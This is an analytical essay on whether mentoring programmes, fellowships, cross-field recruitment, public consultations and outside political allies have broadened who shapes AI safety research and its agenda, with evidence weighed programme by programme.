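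A group can change its membership without changing its agenda, the list of questions it thinks worth answering, so a headcount can't show whether new members have influenced the agenda. Suppose a research institute with ten programmers hires two nurses. If the nurses just run tests that the programmers designed, they have no influence on the agenda. They change it if they mention that hospital staff override a faulty AI on every shift, and the institute starts to study why.

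### Mentoring for women and other under-represented groups

WANBAM began in 2019 as a mentoring programme for women, trans people and non-binary people interested in effective altruism. Each mentee met a more experienced person about once a month for six months. The organisers chose mentoring because the 2019 EA Survey had found that personal contact did most to keep people in the movement. Women were also twice as likely as men to say a lack of diversity or welcome kept them from getting more involved.

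KMF, the programme's director, reported in *WANBAM* (2021) that it had mentored more than 300 people in two years, about 40% of them people of colour. WANBAM had received $182,000 by then, or roughly $600 per mentee. Mentees' average rating of how strongly they would recommend the programme rose from 8.84 out of 10 in the first round to 9.3 in the third.

The evidence on careers was anecdotal. Two mentees won early-career grants from Open Philanthropy. Another had secured funding for a master's degree and put the chance of dropping out without it at 70%. The director said the programme still had to work out how to track changes in mentees' plans.

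WANBAM later became Magnify Mentoring, which accepts people of any gender from under-represented groups, including people from poorer countries and low-income households. In *Magnify Mentoring*, KMF (2025) counted 203 mentees from 51 countries in 2024–25, and 24 changes of plan among those who answered a survey. That is about 12% of all mentees, and the true share would be higher if some who did not answer also changed their plans.

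But people often look for a mentor because they are already thinking about a change, so some of the 24 would have made one anyway. The programme could estimate how many, since it has had more applicants than it could match with mentors. If it drew lots among equally suitable applicants and followed up those with and without mentors a year later, the difference in how many had made a change would be the effect of mentoring.

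The published figures also cover every cause in effective altruism, so they don't show how many mentees went into AI safety. Women's share of EA Survey respondents was a little lower in 2024 than in 2018, the year before WANBAM began. The programme may have been too small to affect that share, or the share might have fallen further without it.

### Black in AI Safety and Ethics

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) launched in late 2025 to train Black researchers and help them find work in the field. In its first appeal for money, BASE argued on grounds of accuracy as well as fairness. It said that people on existing safety teams have similar backgrounds, which raises the risk of correlated errors, and proposed to recruit "uncorrelated, highly competent researchers from the Black community". More than 400 people had filled in a form to express interest in its fellowship.

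BASE set unusually clear targets: at least 80% of fellows completing the programme, 70% finishing a mentored project and publishing something, and 60% moving on to a job, internship or further fellowship. It asked for about $351,000 to run the first six months.

BASE raised only about $15,000 in the twelve months to late 2026, according to its funding appeal, *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*. Of that, $10,000 came from Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and advises BASE. BASE still trained a first cohort of 20 fellows and began a 12-week online course for up to 20 more people. The appeal does not report how many fellows finished or found work in AI safety, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether BASE met its targets.

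BASE planned to teach its fellows with material from ARENA and BlueDot, which also train many other people in AI safety. This weakens the argument about correlated errors, because the fellows may soon make some of the same errors as those other people. Recruits might still bring knowledge that the training doesn't replace, especially if they already have careers in other fields.

One BASE fellow, Mírian Silva, has already worked with Serena Oduro on a study of how rarely safety papers mention race, a question that established safety researchers had neglected. BASE can fairly claim to have influenced what Silva studied. The study came out too recently to tell whether safety researchers will change their own work in response.

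### Programmes in Africa

ILINA, a programme for African researchers, offers recent graduates a seminar followed by a mentored research project on AI and global catastrophic risk. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the programme says it wanted funding to pay each fellow a $12,000 stipend, to bring its pay into line with similar fellowships elsewhere. It also says it has a "creditable record" of helping Africans join top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations, but gives no numbers.

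The organisers of Condor Camp, a short course, surveyed about 25 participants before and after it. According to results published on Manifund, 15 participants named lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering AI safety at the start, and eight did at the end. The number worried about their lack of contacts fell only from 11 to nine. Participants also founded the first AI safety groups at two South African universities, Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch.

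Those results are encouraging for a short course, but people who have just enjoyed a free course tend to rate it generously. The share of participants with career goals in AI safety rose by 12 percentage points, or about three people. A second survey a year later would be more informative, because it could record how many of them had taken jobs in the field.

Cape Town has a fellowship in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the cost at about $20,500 per fellow, more than thirty times what WANBAM spent per mentee. The stipend accounts for nearly half. The programme had money for six fellows and wanted 12 to 15. After the first round, the head of AI Safety South Africa, a partner in the fellowship, praised its "phenomenal outcomes" in Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative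 AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The fellows' research posters are public, so specialists can judge the work.

The outcomes the University of Cape Town lists for its AI safety programme include more than six publications, training for more than 20 researchers, and influence on policy in at least two African countries. It is unclear from the wording whether these are results or goals.

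### Whose agenda do African researchers work on?

The Cape Town fellowship's organisers say they want to shape an African research agenda in AI safety. Such an agenda could include work that accepts the field's existing objectives and work that questions them. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* invites projects that would guide African policymakers to govern AI "in ways aligned with AI safety objectives", which takes those objectives as given. It also invites work based on new data about how AI affects African countries, which might lead researchers to question the objectives.

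Speakers at a roundtable on safe and trusted AI first asked what safety should mean in African contexts. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, Ambassador Philip Tigo opened the discussion by turning attention away from speculative futures. Speakers then discussed what African institutions had already done and whom they might work with.

A Kenyan graduate may read the arguments about losing control of AI and find them convincing, as many British and American graduates have. It would be patronising to treat that as a sign of foreign influence, though a critic could say that ILINA recruits Africans to a programme that people in Oxford and Berkeley wrote. A better test is whether ILINA funds and publishes a fellow who concludes that catastrophic risk should be a low priority for African governments. If it does, its participants have real freedom to change the agenda.

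Training also achieves little if funding later goes to the same places. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in the first funding round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects came from eight countries.

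Much of the fall from 42 countries to eight could have happened without any bias. Only about 7.5% of applications succeeded. At that rate, a country with two applications would have an 86% chance of getting nothing, and many of the 42 may have sent only one or two. To tell whether reviewers favoured some countries, an outsider would need the number of applications from each country and some way to compare their quality.

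### Researchers from other sciences

The Alignment Project also funded work in economics and cognitive science, as well as in mathematics and machine learning theory. In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had called for social scientists to join AI safety, and Irving later became the institute's chief scientist. Their call may have influenced the grants, though a government funder might have wanted several disciplines anyway.

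PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is the best-documented attempt to recruit from other fields. Its organisers think people who study brains, ecosystems or economies know things about intelligent behaviour that computer scientists have missed. It pairs such people with experienced alignment researchers for three months each summer.

The first round, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and related fields, and three from biology. There were also two economists, one chemist and one computational social scientist. Before the fellowship began, the fellows spent six weeks in a reading group that introduced them to AI risk.

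PIBBSS judged that between six and ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. It also thought the fellowship had significantly affected 12 fellows who would otherwise have had little or no contact with the subject. Of ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. These are the organisers' and mentors' own opinions, and the organisers were applying for money to run the programme again. But the organisers were frank about what went wrong, which makes their favourable estimates easier to believe.

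PIBBSS recruited philosophers and physicists easily but had trouble recruiting legal and political theorists, sociologists and people who study institutions. Researchers in those fields are the most likely to ask who controls AI and who answers for it, and critics say people on the forums neglect these questions. Philosophers and physicists are also the outsiders most like the people already on the forums, since they are used to abstract models and long arguments.

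Another problem was that many fellows had academic careers to think about, so they tended to write papers when the PIBBSS organisers would have preferred quicker forum posts. The organisers saw this as a loss because ideas reached the alignment community late. But journal papers go to reviewers outside that community, which the organisers might have counted as a benefit, since the programme was meant to connect separate fields.

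By the third round, in 2024, the fellows were more senior, and more of their projects dealt with current machine learning systems. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* reports that six of eight mentors rated the outcome seven out of ten or higher. One mentor called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper" in mechanistic interpretability. One fellow, Agustín Martínez Suñé, began setting up an AI safety scholarship programme for Argentina.

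The move towards current systems began with a decision by the organisers, who said in PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2023 round that they had begun to focus on more concrete research directions. This probably made the work more useful to other alignment researchers, but it also made the work more like what they were already doing. After the 2024 round, the organisers said they wanted a better balance of directions in future.

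### Did outsiders change any research?

PIBBSS can point to a few cases where knowledge from another field changed alignment research. One of its 2024 fellows, Matthew Clarke, came from biomedical research and studied *sparse autoencoders*, which break a neural network's activity into many features in the hope that each stands for one recognisable idea. Researchers had often treated the features as independent. Clarke found that they tend to occur together, so interpreting them one at a time may miss part of what the network is doing.

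A larger example came from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future. Suppose a machine prints a string of letters according to a hidden internal state. Someone who sees only the letters can't know the state, but can keep a running estimate of how likely each possible state is. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small language model on such strings and found that it represented these estimates internally in the geometric pattern the theory predicted.

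In a fundraising appeal that year, PIBBSS described the result as the most upvoted research post of 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Forum regulars were therefore quite willing to take up an idea from physics. Two of the researchers later founded an organisation, Simplex, to pursue it.

The same appeal mentions a legal paper that Gabriel Weil began as a PIBBSS fellow in 2023. The paper proposes using tort law, which lets people sue for harm, to make AI companies pay for the catastrophic risks they take. Vox covered it, and people in AI safety received it well.

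In all three cases, the outsider brought a new method to a question the field already cared about, either how to see inside a neural network or how to make companies more careful. None of them questioned whether the field had chosen the right questions. This is roughly what one would expect when established alignment researchers mentor every fellow in the programme. The contributions are still valuable, and the field paid attention to them, so it is not completely closed.

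### Bringing safety and ethics together

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to bring together AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who have mostly worked apart. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second a year later, with both groups on the same programme. Nobody appears to have measured whether people who met there went on to work together. Counting the papers that safety and ethics attendees wrote together before and after the conferences would be a simple way to find out.

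Sharing a conference may achieve little. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which the two fields deal with their disagreements:

- In *radical confrontation*, each side mainly tries to discredit the other.
- In *disengagement*, people avoid the dispute, for example by saying that they would rather get on with technical work.
- In *compartmentalised coexistence*, they share conferences and committees but talk past each other, perhaps agreeing that one side will handle fairness and the other alignment.
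- In *critical bridging*, they state where they disagree and look for particular problems they can work on together.

A conference with one panel on bias and another on loss of control looks balanced, but if the audiences never mix, everyone leaves with the views they came with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that one side can borrow the other's language as cover, without changing its own methods or priorities.

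They recommend starting with shared problems because reconciling the two sides' moral and political views would be much harder. They compared 3,550 papers and found many such problems. Researchers in both fields worry that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI systems can do, that nobody outside a company knows what data it used, and that governments have no adequate way to oversee AI. Both groups also study how to teach a system what people value.

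If a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. An ethics researcher might worry that the score hides poor results for some groups of users, while a safety researcher might worry that it hides a dangerous ability or a tendency to fail. They could build a better test together without agreeing on whether AI is likely to kill everyone.

The proposal has no results yet, and it acknowledges two problems that it leaves out: money and lobbying may do more than ideas to keep the fields apart, and compromise could weaken demands that ought to stay strong. For instance, if a company invites its critics to design a test with it, they may become less willing to say that the product should not exist. The proposal also asks whether joint doctoral programmes or shared standards for peer review would mix the communities better, but nobody has tried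 these on a large enough scale to find out.

### Checking claims whoever makes them

A field might also catch its shared mistakes by changing how it checks claims, even if the same people stay in it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, proposed a code for this in July 2026. Its eight principles would oblige researchers to do the following, among other things:

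- register their hypotheses in advance and release their code, data and models, unless publication would be dangerous;
- report failures and null results as well as successes;
- commission at least one independent, hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim;
- keep an up-to-date list of what they don't know.

Reviewers would score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. A company that withheld something for safety or commercial reasons would have to list what it withheld, explain why, and say how someone could get access.

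Navaie also read ten alignment papers to see how common such practices already are.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Releases enough material for others to examine | 1 | 2–40% |
| Reports results completely | 1 | 2–40% |
| Cites an independent check of its main claim | 0 | 0–28% |

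It is probably uncommon for alignment papers to cite an independent check, although the last row covers only ten papers, all judged by one person. If a quarter of alignment papers cited one, a random sample of ten would contain none only about 6% of the time. However, new papers are bound to do badly on this measure, because nobody can replicate a result before it appears.

In a separate test of the scoring system on eight papers, chance-corrected agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. So people can use the system fairly consistently, but this doesn't show that papers with high scores are more often right. Navaie proposes four further stages of testing.

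The code is hard to adopt in practice because a laboratory that adopts it alone will publish its failures while its rivals publish only successes. Navaie recognises this and looks to institutions such as funders and publishers to get all laboratories to adopt it at the same time.

The code would also do less about narrowness than it might seem. Two teams can be independent, in that neither works for the other, and still share friends, funders and a belief that superintelligence is near. A hostile replication by the second team would catch a programming error in the first team's experiment, but it would be less likely to catch a mistaken idea of what the experiment measured. Mistakes of that kind were the main complaint of the scientists who compared research on scheming with the ape language studies. Cross-disciplinary audits, which are also part of the eighth principle, would be more likely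 to catch such mistakes.

### Asking the public

Some organisations have consulted people who don't work in AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that experiments with public decision-making about technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool for writing short statements and voting on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

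The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements and turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution", a written list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained a small model on each constitution. The models did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories.

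When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. One principle is a small result from consulting 1,000 people, but this is one of the few public consultations whose effect on the behaviour of a widely used AI system can be traced.

Anthropic chose the question, however. Participants could say how a chatbot should talk to people, but not whether the company should build more powerful ones, how fast, or who should profit. In Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, consultation is on a middle rung. Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, classed it as tokenism when officials ask for residents' views but stay free to ignore them. Residents reach the upper rungs only when they share or hold the power to decide.

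By that standard, the 2023 exercise was consultation. Whether it was for show depends on what Anthropic would have done with an answer it disliked. If 1,000 Americans had asked for a chatbot that drove away half of Anthropic's customers, the company could have declined. Almost any business that surveys its customers can also reject what they ask for, and few people call that dishonest. The charge of tokenism becomes fair when a company presents the results as public consent.

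The Collective Intelligence Project has since expanded worldwide with its Global Dialogues, which began in 2024. It repeatedly puts questions about AI to roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries, who also write their own opinions and vote on other people's. Participants trusted AI chatbots more than the companies that make them. Repeating the exercise lets the project track changes in opinion. But participants answer online, which leaves out the billions of people with poor or no internet access. The companies and governments that read the results also decide for themselves what to do with them.

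### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have widened participation more formally through the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what dangers it poses. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members to the panel that advised on the first full edition, in January 2025. The countries included China, India and Saudi Arabia, as well as three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three in Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico). The panel was far more varied by country than any survey sample from the forums.

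Members of the panel advised, but a separate group of independent experts had full discretion over the text. This protects the report from governments that might want to hide an inconvenient finding. It also means that panel members could not insist on changes.

The 2025 edition covered loss of control and biological weapons, but it also had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, and the gap between countries that can develop AI and those that can't. The second edition, in February 2026, again drew on nominees from about 30 countries, but concentrated on risks from the most capable systems. Most of those other subjects no longer had their own sections.

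There were sensible reasons to narrow the list of risks, since a shorter list allows more depth and other bodies study the subjects left out. But the panel stayed about as international as before, so counting the countries represented would not have revealed that the report covered fewer risks.

### Allies from outside the field

The largest change in who argues about AI risk has come mostly from outside fellowships and mentoring. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon (once Donald Trump's chief strategist), Susan Rice (Barack Obama's national security adviser), Prince Harry, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

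The signatories were more politically varied than the respondents to any survey of the forums, but an organisation with long-standing ties to AI safety wrote the statement. Bannon and Rice were new supporters, though the statement's central idea, a machine that surpasses people at almost everything, has been discussed on the forums since the beginning. They may also have signed for quite different reasons, since signatories had to agree only on what should happen, not on why.

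The statement's demand for public support is more of a departure. Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that a small group was deciding which dangers everyone else must live with, and the statement would give the public a veto. There is no evidence that they persuaded anyone at the Future of Life Institute, which may have included the condition mainly because a ban needs voters' support.

Pope Leo XIV has raised different questions. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026) reports that in October he warned AI scientists against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because it could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them. He also said that people must keep oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use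 of force. While forum members often argue about what an AI might want, the pope was more concerned that people might avoid responsibility for what AI systems do. Ethics researchers have long made a similar complaint about companies that blame an algorithm.

American voters had more ordinary concerns in the November 2026 elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents usually talked about bills, water and air pollution. Transformer judged that AI decided few races outside such local contests, but that campaign groups in favour of safety rules did well and the industry's groups did badly.

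Voters who want fewer data centres may slow AI development more than any LessWrong post has, even if they care little about misalignment. Politicians who need their support will have to address electricity prices and jobs, whether or not safety researchers think those matter most. These voters have already widened the political agenda on AI, but there is no sign that they have changed what alignment researchers study.
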